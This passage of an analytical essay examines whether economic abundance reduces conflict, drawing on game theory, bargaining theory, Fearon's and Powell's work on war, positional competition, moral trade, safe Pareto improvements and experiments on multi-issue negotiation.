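The example does not force that conclusion, because the function −1/q is also context-independent and makes doubling an income of $100,000 worth 1,000 times as much as doubling one of $100 million. The two explanations make different predictions about people who have already become rich. Under −1/q, they stay relaxed about how large a share they get. If the vantage point matters instead, people who have grown used to $100 million may want to double it as keenly as they once wanted to double $100,000.

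This is why Drexler adds that the parties must face what amounts to a single decision about the whole expansion. Seventeen rounds of 50% growth also multiply the pie about a thousandfold. But if the parties have logarithmic utility, start each round with equal shares and consider only that round, the break-even risk is 59% every time, so they are much more tempted to grab in each of the 17 rounds than they would be in a single decision.

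### When a fight does not stop the growth

The model assumes that a failed grab cancels the growth. Suppose instead that the pie grows anyway and the failed grabber gets 10% of it. The break-even risk is then 50% for linear utility, 27% for logarithmic utility and 10% for −1/q, however much the pie grows. So with any of these functions, abundance deters a grab only to the extent that fighting endangers the abundance. A major war between industrial powers would endanger it, but a race to claim territory might not. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources in space among the challenges that very rapid technological progress could bring.

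The risk of failure also depends on whether B resists, and growth affects that decision. B gets 0.1K if it gives in and keeps 0.5 if it fights back and the growth fails. Giving in is therefore worse than fighting until K reaches 5. Above that, B has a material reason to accept the smaller share, and A may know it.

Suppose that either party can grab and that the growth fails if both do. Below K = 5, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by grabbing, whatever the other does. Above K = 5, it is a game of chicken, in which each does better to grab if the other yields and to yield if the other grabs. One stable outcome is that A always grabs and B always yields, which gives each side a motive to be the first to commit to grabbing. In another equilibrium, both choose at random. At K = 1,000, each party in this equilibrium grabs 10% of the time under logarithmic utility, so both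 grab 1% of the time. Under linear utility, each grabs 80% of the time and both grab 64% of the time.

Abundance can make open conflict rare without making the division equal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* notes that the parties' relative power determines how much weight each gets in a compromise. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating to fighting. If Fearon is right, even rivals over a fixed pie have a peaceful deal that both would prefer to war. When they fight anyway, it may be because they misjudge each other's strength or do not trust each other to keep the deal. A larger pie gives them more to lose by fighting, but it does not supply the missing information or trust.

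### Status, power and security

Drexler thinks competition for land drove early tribal warfare, but that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear for one's security have since become partly independent causes of conflict. He thinks the effects of resource competition would persist even if the competition ended.

He also concedes that a desire for relative status limits how far growth can align people's goals. He replies that everyone could live very well even if disparities in wealth stayed the same. In the talk, future billionaires build starships and the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft". This might satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but it offers less to those who want to rise, because rank is a positional good. The next section covers contests over such goods.

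Power over others is a harder case still, and Drexler calls it "problematic". One party can have it only if another is subject to it, so growth cannot give everyone more of it.

Drexler's argument depends most heavily on his claim that parties with very unequal resources can still be safe from one another. If A has 900 units and B has 100, A may be able to buy the means to take B's share as well. B would have good reason to resist the unequal division, even though 100 units is far more than it had before. In the talk, Drexler described the security dilemma, in which each side's "defensive" weapons look aggressive to the other and an arms race follows, and he suggested genuinely defensive systems as a way out. Without such systems, greater abundance also means more resources for weapons. But the essay doesn't argue for its claim that unequal parties can be safe, and Drexler himself says the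 subject needs more investigation.

### Wants that do not level off

Abundance does little to deter parties with linear utility from conflict, so it matters how common linear wants are. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that self-interested wants usually have rapidly diminishing returns, while altruistic wants have returns that diminish more slowly and may be linear. A tenth house adds little to its owner's comfort, but the tenth life saved may matter to a donor as much as the first. As people get richer, they will therefore spend more of each additional dollar on whichever of their wants has the most slowly diminishing returns.

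This can reverse Drexler's effect. Suppose each party has logarithmic utility from what it spends on itself and also gains 0.1 units of utility from each unit it spends on a cause. It will spend only on itself until it has 10 units, which is 20 times its original holding, and will give everything beyond that to the cause. In the original model, where a failed grab stops the growth, the break-even risk for such a party is:

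- 59% at K = 1.5
- 20% at K = 10
- 36% at K = 100
- 43% at K = 1,000

Moderate abundance calms these parties, but extreme abundance makes them nearly as willing to gamble as people who cared only about the cause from the start.

The wants that remain may not be generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention people who might want galaxies as collector's items, or more and more shrines to themselves. They also doubt that wealth reliably makes people altruistic. They estimate that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without shrinking them, but they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. This is weak evidence about what far richer people would do, but it does little to support the hope that abundance will turn most spending towards the common good.

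### Moral trade

People who want to improve the world in different ways can still make deals. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Such trade extends logrolling from interests to values.

In one of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her coworker Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. An onlooker points out that their donations will work against each other and suggests that they instead give the money to Oxfam, which they both support. Neither changes their mind about guns, but they agree because each would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than $1,000 go to each side of the gun debate.

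The deal can still work if the two donors disagree somewhat about whose donation would achieve more. Suppose Rebecca thinks her side uses money twice as well as Christopher's. She would then value the original pair of donations the same as a single $500 donation to gun rights. The swap sends $2,000 to Oxfam instead, so she gains if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to gun rights. Even if she thought Christopher's donation would accomplish nothing, she would gain if a dollar to Oxfam did more than half as much good.

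One objection is that people who do the right thing only as part of a bargain have the wrong motives. Ord replies that it would be strange to see nothing morally better in a world where poor people get help, and that societies already give people nonmoral reasons to behave well, for instance by threatening murderers with prison. Another objection is that a trade may make the world worse according to people who took no part in it. Ord accepts this but expects, without offering proof, that trades will also often please outsiders and that the losses are unlikely to outweigh the gains if people of all moral views take part.

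Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Rebecca needs to know that Christopher redirected his money, and receipts or a deposit that he forfeits if he cheats could assure her of that. She also needs to know that he would have given $1,000 to gun control without the deal. No contract can establish what someone would otherwise have done, so Ord thinks moral trade works best over short periods and between people who know each other's character.

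A model by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, shows why trust is especially hard to establish among committed opponents. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100 for their own party and could agree to give it to public parks instead. Each values a dollar to their own party at γ, a dollar to the other party at −γ, and a dollar to parks at α. If both give to their parties, the donations cancel and each gets 0, whereas if both give to parks, each gets 200α. Someone who agrees to the trade but gives to their own party anyway gets 100γ + 100α, which is better than keeping the promise whenever γ is greater than α. Pelc infers that stronger partisans will find the trade less attractive. By his formula, however, stronger convictions don't change what each side gains from a completed trade, and only increase the temptation to cheat.

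Pelc also asked Americans whether they would accept such deals. In a survey of 2,244 people, 86% said yes to a swap of $100 political donations and 73% to a swap between pro-choice and pro-life donors. In the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 83% of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans accepted a political swap, including 78% of strong partisans. But the money was imaginary, so agreeing cost respondents nothing and nobody had a chance to cheat.

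Their reservations differed by issue. Among those who considered the political swap, 27% chose distrust of the other person as their main concern, and 18% chose one of two moral objections: that the deal would betray their beliefs, or that people should not make deals on the basis of political or moral beliefs. For the abortion swap, 23% chose distrust and 29% chose a moral objection. Reading about vote trading in Congress beforehand made people less willing to accept a deal, although Pelc had expected it to make such deals seem normal. Some people apparently object to trading on their convictions at all, and larger gains may not persuade them.

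The swap also requires a cause that both sides support. Pelc argues that political polarization makes such causes harder to find, because opinions on more and more issues line up with party. The option space for moral trade can therefore shrink while a country gets richer.

With great wealth, some moral trades could require each side to give up very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a majority that would be content with a comfortable, familiar utopia, and a minority of total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, each group would get nearly everything it wanted, because the majority would gain little from having more than one galaxy.

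Two groups with linear wants have much less to offer each other. Each can use every galaxy, so they must divide a single good unless the same resources can serve both sets of values. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Similar values can be harder to combine than different ones. Two groups that care about worship but have different gods may gain less from a deal with each other than from a deal with environmentalists.

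MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if people struck a Nash bargain now, those whose wants mostly level off could get most of what they want with fairly few resources. Once these people are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy. This is a reason to agree on shares before the growth arrives.

### Threats between parties with opposed values

People who know what others value can also exploit them. Ord gives the example of someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat and starts eating it in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to stop. He doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop offering payment if they believed the offers did more harm than good. But a vegetarian who meets a committed meat-eater may still gain by paying him, even if the practice of paying leaves vegetarians worse off as a group.

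MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a deliberate version. Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If Bob gives in, Alice uses the resources for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

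Opposed values make such threats easier to carry out, because the harm that Bob dreads does not bother Alice. Abundance makes them easier still. If carrying out a threat takes one unit of resources, that is a tenth of Alice's wealth when she has 10 units and only a five-hundredth when she has 500. Diminishing returns weaken her reason to grab Bob's share, but they also reduce how much she loses by using resources to harm the things he cares about.

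Carrying out even a few threats could outweigh much of the benefit of abundance. In a footnote in *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes his essay with Moorhouse, MacAskill considers a case in which people spend 1% of all resources carrying out the worst possible threats. If bad things count only as much as good things, the value of the future falls by 2 percentage points, but if they count 100 times as much, the future as a whole is worse than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who have scruples about making threats could lose most of their resources to people who don't.

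Laws against extortion help only in part. Courts punish threats of violence, but Bob can legally ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that it is very hard to draw an objective line that excludes all value-destroying threats, and they are not sure that groups with different values would agree to such a line or keep to it. The parties may not even agree on whether a proposal is a threat. *Kidneys, trade, sacredness, and space travel* makes this point about organ sales, where a desperately poor seller and a desperately ill buyer may both be honestly unsure whether the deal is a trade or extortion.

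## How new capabilities create externalities and contests for rank

Alice could threaten Bob's animals because she could hurt them without anyone else's agreement. New powers to act alone can also leave everybody poorer, including the people who use them, even if nobody makes a threat or wishes anyone harm.

### A raid that leaves both villages poorer

Suppose two neighbouring villages get 3 each from farming. Then both learn to raid. If only one raids, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both raid, they trample most of each other's crops and get 1 each.

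| Upstream, downstream | Downstream holds back | Downstream raids |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Upstream raids | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A village does better by raiding whatever its neighbour does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the neighbour holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour raids. So both raid, and each drops from 3 to 1. The old outcome is still possible, but neither village can bring it about alone. General abundance doesn't help either, because raiding would still be the better choice if every number in the table were ten times larger.

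If somebody enforces an agreement not to raid, each side gets 3 again. Any fine over 2 is enough, because raiding a peaceful neighbour then brings in less than 3.

Without an enforcer, the villages may still keep the peace if they expect to go on living side by side. Suppose each holds back until the other raids, then raids every season afterwards. A village that raids first gains 2 now but loses 2 in every later season, so holding back is worthwhile if it values next season's harvest at least half as much as this season's. Better weapons make peace harder to keep. If they raised the return from a successful raid from 5 to 21, the village would have to value next season's harvest at least nine-tenths as much as this season's.

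### Coase's argument

Economists before 1960 usually treated an externality as something one party does to another, and concluded that the government should make the first party pay. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that preventing harm to one party also harms the other. For example, stopping a factory's smoke to protect the neighbours harms the factory. Someone has to decide which harm to allow, and the parties can often settle that by bargaining.

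Suppose the upstream village wants a dam that is worth 5 to it but would cost the downstream village 8. If upstream has the right to build, downstream will pay it something between 5 and 8 not to. If downstream has the right to the water, upstream would have to offer at least 8 for permission, which is more than the dam is worth. Upstream doesn't build the dam in either case, but it would in both if the dam were worth 10 to it. The claim that bargaining leads to the same efficient outcome whoever starts with the right became known as the Coase theorem. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), Coase never meant to offer a theorem, and his discussion of negotiated solutions was "little more than a convenient fiction" for exposing errors in the older theory.

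The fiction needs several things to be true:

- **The rights are clear.** If nobody knows who owns the water, each village may prefer to wait for a court to award it the river for free.
- **Bargaining is cheap.** Stopping the dam saves 3 in total. If lawyers and surveyors cost 4, there is no deal, and an upstream village with the right to build goes ahead. (One hope for AI agents is that they will lower such costs.)
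- **Someone enforces the deal.** Otherwise upstream can take the money and build anyway.
- **There are few parties.** If the loss of 8 falls on 80 farms at 0.1 each, every farmer would like the other 79 to pay. If each farmer instead had a veto over a dam worth 10, each could hold out for most of the 2 units of net gain.

Even when all of this holds, the invention of the dam can leave the downstream village worse off. If upstream has the right to build, downstream must now pay at least 5 for water it used to get for free, and upstream has a reason to draw up plans for dams it does not need.

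### Why parties miss a deal that both prefer

Enforcement is scarcest between states because no court has the power to punish them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states ever fight, given that war is costly. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon considers three reasons why they might fail to agree on such a split.

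Private information can prevent states from reaching a settlement. If each state has secret reasons to feel certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can give both that much. They could share what they know, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew much more about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing its plans would have made Japan less likely to win.

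Another possible reason is that some stakes cannot be divided. Fearon mentions a throne and, in domestic politics, abortion, but he finds neither example wholly convincing, because side payments, alternation or a lottery can usually create a compromise. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that war is itself an expensive lottery. If the $100 were indivisible, tossing a coin for it would be worth $50 to each state, while fighting at the same odds would be worth $30. But the loser of the toss might refuse to hand over the prize, so Powell concludes that indivisible stakes are really a problem of commitment. His argument assumes that the parties care only about who gets the prize and what the fight costs, whereas someone who holds a sacred value may object to the coin toss itself.

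Commitment problems are Fearon's remaining explanation, and new capabilities can create them directly. If new weapons give whichever state attacks first a 75% chance of winning the $100, attacking is worth $55 to either state, and no split gives both that much. Both would still prefer an even split to war, but neither can trust the other to stick to it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition, which could keep the villages at peace, does not help here because a gunslinger who is shot dead cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, because the European powers of July 1914 had been at peace with the same military technology. He thinks they more likely make other problems worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

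### When power shifts quickly

A state may also be unable to promise that it will stay moderate once it is strong. We can use Powell's model to work out when this leads to war.

Suppose two states share an income of 1 per year, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so the whole income stream is worth 10. A war would destroy 20% of the stream and give the rest to the winner. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and will have a 70% chance from next year on.

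If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6. If it waits, it can get at most the entire income of 1 this year. From next year on, the rising state could secure the equivalent of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by fighting, so it will never settle for less, which leaves the declining state at most 0.44 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96, which is less than 5.6, so the declining state attacks.

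Both states would prefer a treaty that gave the declining state 60% of the income forever. It would be worth 6 to the declining state and 4 to the rising one, which expects only 2.4 from a war this year. But next year the rising state could expect 5.6 from a war, so it would have no reason to honour the treaty. According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked.

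The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning climbed by 10 percentage points a year for four years, from 30% to 70%. The declining state could then take all the income for four years and 0.44 a year after that, which is worth about 6.3. This is more than the 5.6 it would expect from attacking, so the two can avoid war.

The rising state can also gain by giving up some of its new strength. If it let its chance of winning rise only to 60%, the declining state could get 5.68 from peace and would not need to attack. The rising state would get 4.32, compared with 2.4 from the war it would otherwise face. Fearon sees something like this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

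Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power explain more about war than the standard accounts based on secret information do. After a few years of a long civil war, the fighters usually know each other's strength well, yet they keep fighting. Britain became more willing to go to war in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

### Attack and defence

Whether a new capability tempts anyone to attack depends partly on how well the other side can defend itself. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when both sides increase their investments together. In their two main models, rising investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

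In one model, a program contains N flaws, of which an attacker finds A and a defender finds and repairs D. If their searches are independent, the attacker is left with an expected A × (1 − D/N) flaws that the defender has missed. If both search equally hard, this number rises with more searching until each finds half the flaws, then falls to zero when each finds them all.

The other model describes an invasion along a border. In the version shown below, there are ten places to attack, at most one unit of troops can fight effectively at each, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

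| Investment by each side | Flaws known only to the attacker, out of 10 | Invading force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Early investment helps the attacker exploit gaps, and later investment lets the defender close them. This pattern holds only if the places to attack are limited and the defender has the advantage wherever both sides are at full strength. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may fit the pattern, but missile defence probably does not. In software, defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. They benefit if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws. The calculations in the table assume equal investment, so they do not cover a sudden jump in one side's capability.

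Growth that gradually moves the advantage from attack to defence could make states worse off before it makes them better off, if the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* is right. In that model, states do best when defence is much easier than attack. They do worse when attack is much easier, but the wars are at least short and use few resources. They do worst in between, where they pay for large armies to deter each other and the wars that still happen are big.

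### Contests for a prize

Some rivals compete without attacking each other, as when firms lobby for the same licence or candidates for the same job spend years collecting qualifications. In the standard lottery contest, n equal contestants compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is their share of total spending.

If one contestant spends x and the others spend S between them, that contestant can expect to gain Vx/(x + S) − x. The best choice of x is where one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit of expected winnings, which means VS/(x + S)² = 1. Since all the contestants are alike, S = (n − 1)x, and each spends

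x = V(n − 1)/n²

Total spending is V(n − 1)/n, so two contestants use up half the value of the prize and ten use up 90%. For a prize of 100:

| Contestants | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected net gain for each | Expected gain for each if they drew lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

They would all be better off drawing lots, which would give each the same chance of winning without any spending. But if the others spent nothing, any one of them could be almost certain of winning by spending a little.

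Spending rises in proportion to the prize. If the prize doubles from 100 to 200, two contestants spend 50 each instead of 25. They are still better off if the prize itself has improved, as when a disputed oilfield turns out to hold twice as much oil, because each one's expected net gain rises from 25 to 50. But if the contestants have merely become richer and are willing to pay 200 for the same position, they spend twice as much and there is still only one position to win. New technology can also make a contest cheaper to enter. If that raises the number of contestants from two to ten, their combined net gain from a prize of 100 falls from 50 to 10.

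Whether the spending is wasted depends on what it pays for. When rich families bid up the price of a seaside plot, the money goes to the seller, but hiring lobbyists to change the planning rules in their favour uses up time that could have gone to other work. Henderson, in *some status games are worth playing*, cites Congleton's related point that some status contests benefit people who are not competing. For instance, scientists racing for a prize may discover a useful drug.

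### Rank and rising incomes

Hirsch based his argument about the limits of growth on contests for rank, including those in education. As more people earn degrees, employers ask for higher qualifications for the same number of leadership jobs, and everyone has to study longer to keep the same rank among applicants. Frank argues that such rivalry also leads people to spend too much on strongly positional goods such as houses and too little on time off.

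This can make a general rise in income harmful. In a simplified example, two neighbours each choose between a small house that costs 2 units of money and a large one that costs 6. Each unit left over is worth 1 point. The large house is no more comfortable than the small one, but having a bigger house than the neighbour adds 5 points, and having a smaller one subtracts 5.

With an income of 5 each, neither neighbour can afford a large house, so both buy small ones and get 3 points each. Now both incomes rise to 7. If one neighbour buys a small house, the other gets 5 points from a small house and 6 from a large one. If one buys a large house, the other gets 0 points from a small house and 1 from a large one. Both therefore buy large houses and get 1 point each, 2 fewer than when they were poorer. They get back to 3 points each only when their incomes reach 9.

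*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) analyses a population of people with different incomes who care about how their spending on a visible good ranks. In equilibrium, everyone spends too much on it. Compared with people on the same income in a poorer society, almost everyone in a richer society spends even more on the good, and people at any given income are worse off. For example, someone who earns $50,000 is worse off if the neighbours get rich and their own income stays the same. People whose own incomes rise are not necessarily worse off, although the example of the two houses shows that they can be.

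Hopkins and Kornienko also found that the poor are worse off in a more equal society. Competition for rank is more intense when incomes are close together, because a little extra spending is enough to overtake many people.

### Taxes, separate rankings and commitments

A tax can stop the neighbours from competing. Any tax of more than 1 on large houses makes the small house the better choice whatever the other neighbour does. At an income of 7, both then end up with 5 points, and neither pays the tax. In the lottery contest, a 100% tax on spending would halve spending on the contest, though the rivalry would continue. With two contestants and a prize of 100, each would spend 12.5 on the contest and pay 12.5 in tax. Their chances of winning would stay the same, and the government could return the 25 units of revenue to them. Frank has long argued for a progressive consumption tax for similar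 reasons.

Such a tax works less well if people can compete over something untaxed, and it can discourage contests that benefit outsiders. It also may not help everyone. In *Cardinal Sins?*, Hopkins finds that the best pattern of consumption makes everyone better off than free competition does if people want to outdo each other, but makes the rich worse off if people dislike inequality itself. The rich then have a reason to oppose it. A tax also can't restrain an arms race between two states, because there is no government above them to impose it.

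Having many separate rankings also reduces waste. Ten people competing for one prize of 100 spend 90 in total. If they split into five pairs, each competing for a prize of 20, they spend 50. With ten pursuits and one person in each, they would spend nothing. This works only if people care about their place in the smaller ranking, and the best chess player in a village may still compare houses with the best singer.

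Binding commitments would solve the raid game, and they would let a rising state promise to stay moderate. But the power to commit is also a new capability that the parties can misuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before finding out that they are incompatible.

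### Safe Pareto improvements

Two parties may agree that fighting is wasteful and still be unable to agree on an alternative, because each expects to win. A compromise then looks like a loss to both. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for changes that leave both better off however the dispute would have turned out.

In their example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide how to act. A commission can send an army to demand the desert, or use the army only to defend its own territory and let the other country have the desert. These are the payoffs:

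| Aliceland, Bobbesia | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also go without armies and send only their leaders to make demands. If both leaders demanded the desert, there would be no war, and each country would get 1. The other payoffs would be the same as in the table. But a country without an army is helpless against one with an army, so neither commission would choose to go unarmed by itself.

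The two parliaments can do better by changing the commissions' instructions. Each parliament tells its commission not to raise an army, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war, worth −3. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The commissions now face the same table of numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But whenever they would have gone to war, their leaders argue instead, and each country gets 1 rather than −3. Every other outcome is unchanged.

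Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because neither country can lose from it and neither has to predict what the commissions will do. For example, if each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, there would be a war one time in 16, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The result assumes that the commissions never choose an action that is worse for them than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

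The unarmed options make this possible. Nobody would have used them without binding instructions, but together the two prevent the war. They do not settle who should get the desert, and a country that would have ended up with 0 still ends up with 0.

A similar approach works for parties who can pay each other or make bets. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers two players in a game of chicken. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players write down their choices and commit to carrying them out, with one exception. If both write "dare", they both swerve, which gives them 6 in total, and then pay 24 to an outsider. This still leaves them at −9 each, so their incentives are the same as in the original game. They profit by selling the right to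 the 24 in advance. If each would dare one time in six, that right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and selling it at that price raises their combined average payoff from 5.33 to 6.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common and larger. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they give the players more ways to divide the gains. The players may therefore avoid one bargaining problem but face another over which improvement to adopt.

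Either side may also be unwilling to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that parties who expect conflict to do little damage may make bolder demands. If Aliceland appointed a more aggressive commission because war was no longer possible, Bobbesia would end up with 0 more often and might regret the arrangement. Bobbesia would therefore want assurance that Aliceland's demands are the same as they would have been if Bobbesia had refused. As with moral trade, this is hard to verify.

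## Experiments on people negotiating over more issues

Real negotiators have to find out what the other side wants, unlike Nash's bargainers or the parliaments of Aliceland and Bobbesia. For about 50 years, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly by giving pairs of students several issues to settle and scoring the agreements. If a larger option space makes conflicts easier to resolve, pairs with more issues to trade should reach better deals.

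### The standard experiment

Arnold and O'Connor, in *When less is more*, had 312 students work in pairs to plan a class trip. One student in each pair represented classmates interested in technology, and the other represented classmates interested in entrepreneurship. Each had a private table of points for their own side. The simpler version had three issues, each with five possible settlements. On each issue, the points fell in equal steps from the number shown below for a side's favourite settlement to zero for the other side's favourite.

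| Issue | Technology side's favourite | Entrepreneurship side's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites to visit | 5 sites (800 points) | 13 sites (100 points) |
| Assignment | Journal (400 points) | Analysis (400 points) |
| Mix of businesses | Mix E (100 points) | Mix A (800 points) |

If the students settle on the middle option for every issue, each side gets 650 points. If the technology side chooses the number of sites, the entrepreneurship side chooses the mix, and they split the difference on the assignment, each gets 1,000. Logrolling thus raises the joint gain from 1,300 to 2,000. The assignment can't add to the joint gain, because the other side loses every point that one side gains on it.

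Some versions of the experiment also include a compatible issue, on which both sides want the same thing without knowing it. Suppose each side gets 100 points for a trip in week 12 and nothing for a trip in week 8. Two students who assume they disagree may "compromise" on week 10 and get 50 points each, when both could have had 100.

Researchers record the joint gain from each agreement and count the negotiations that end without one (impasses). Because they write the tables, they know exactly how good every possible deal is. But the tables also settle in advance much of what people argue about outside the laboratory. Arnold and O'Connor's students did not have to work out what they wanted, or how many extra sites would make up for a worse assignment. This design suits conflicts over interests better than conflicts over values, in which a party may refuse to put a number on an option. The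 students took part for course credit, so they had little at stake.

Neither student could do anything alone except refuse to agree, whereas the upstream village could build a dam. James Sebenius, who studied international negotiations, points out that adding or removing issues can produce joint gains, but can also help one side exploit its power, or can leave no deal that both sides would accept. Researchers can learn little about such uses of power from an experiment that gives neither participant any power to use.

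### Why people miss deals that both would prefer

*Social Perception in Negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that people tend to start with a fixed-pie belief. They assume the other side wants the opposite of what they want and cares most about the same issues. Someone who believes this has no reason to look for trades.

Arnold and O'Connor's results show that people may learn little about each other by talking. After the negotiation, each student filled in a blank copy of the other side's table, and the researchers added up the errors. One can work out from the tables that a student who still fully held the fixed-pie belief would be wrong by 3,500 points, whether there were three issues or seven. The average error was 2,984 points for students who had negotiated three issues and 3,459 for those who had negotiated seven. On average, the seven-issue group therefore knew hardly more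 about the other side's table than someone who fully held the belief. They did not necessarily all hold it, since people can guess wrongly in other ways.

The fixed-pie belief also explains the pointless compromise on week 10. Thompson and Hrebec (1996) called such results "lose-lose agreements", because both sides would have preferred another available deal. Adding more options would not have helped these students, because they had already overlooked a good one.

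Larger groups may be less prone to this mistake. In the three studies in *The 'fixed' pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, people in multiparty negotiations held weaker fixed-pie beliefs than people negotiating in pairs, and their agreements were just as efficient despite the added complexity.

### The effect of the number of issues

Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?*, tested whether the trades that extra issues make possible outweigh the added complexity. They pooled experiments that differed in their tasks and in the number of issues. Across 38,063 negotiations, they found no significant relation between the number of issues and joint gains up to three issues, and a negative relation above three. Across 21,271 negotiations, they found no relation between the number of issues and how often people reached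 an impasse.

A trade needs at least two issues, so the flat part of this result covers little more than the step from two issues to three. It does not contradict the village example, where adding good B made a trade possible.

The impasse result is also less informative than it looks, because agreement is usually easy in these experiments. Only 5% of Arnold and O'Connor's pairs failed to agree, so there was little room for extra issues to reduce the number of impasses.

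*On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces* (Warsitzka, 2020), an earlier analysis of 22,914 negotiations from 172 articles, compared joint gains across tasks by expressing each as a percentage of the highest joint gain possible in that task. The average was about 85%, which is less impressive given that students planning the class trip could get 65% just by choosing the middle option every time.

In this earlier analysis, the decline started after five issues, not three, so the exact threshold seems to depend on the data. Warsitzka puts the decline at 2.33 percentage points for each additional issue, but in the thesis's equation, 2.33 is the change in the slope at five issues. The slope before that point was 0.94, a slight rise that Warsitzka could not distinguish from zero, so the decline afterwards is only about 1.4 points per issue. Warsitzka's separate models of negotiations with at least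 five issues give a decline of about 1.5 to 2 points per issue. On these figures, people with eight issues would achieve 4 to 6 points less of the possible joint gain than people with five.

Warsitzka expected some negotiators to cope better than others with long lists of issues. Experience raised the share of the possible gain by 2.4 points, and each additional team member raised it by about 2.2. But neither these factors nor having fewer possible settlements per issue made the decline less steep. People with a particular reason to think carefully, such as having to justify how they negotiated, did no better, although only five of the 154 results in that comparison came from such people. Warsitzka and colleagues found no evidence in the larger data set that any factor they tested changed the effect.

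In negotiations with at least five issues, people who were rewarded with money for their performance achieved 5.2 points less of the possible joint gain than others. Most of these rewards depended on a person's own points, not on the pair's total. People in real disputes also tend to care most about their own results, so experiments with little or no money at stake may overstate how good they are at finding joint gains.

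These experiments compare different tasks, and a task with eight issues may differ from one with three in other ways. Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conflict Strength* that the mix of cooperative and competitive incentives in a task determines what kind of conflict it is. To isolate the effect of the number of issues, researchers have to hold those incentives constant.

### Why extra issues get in the way

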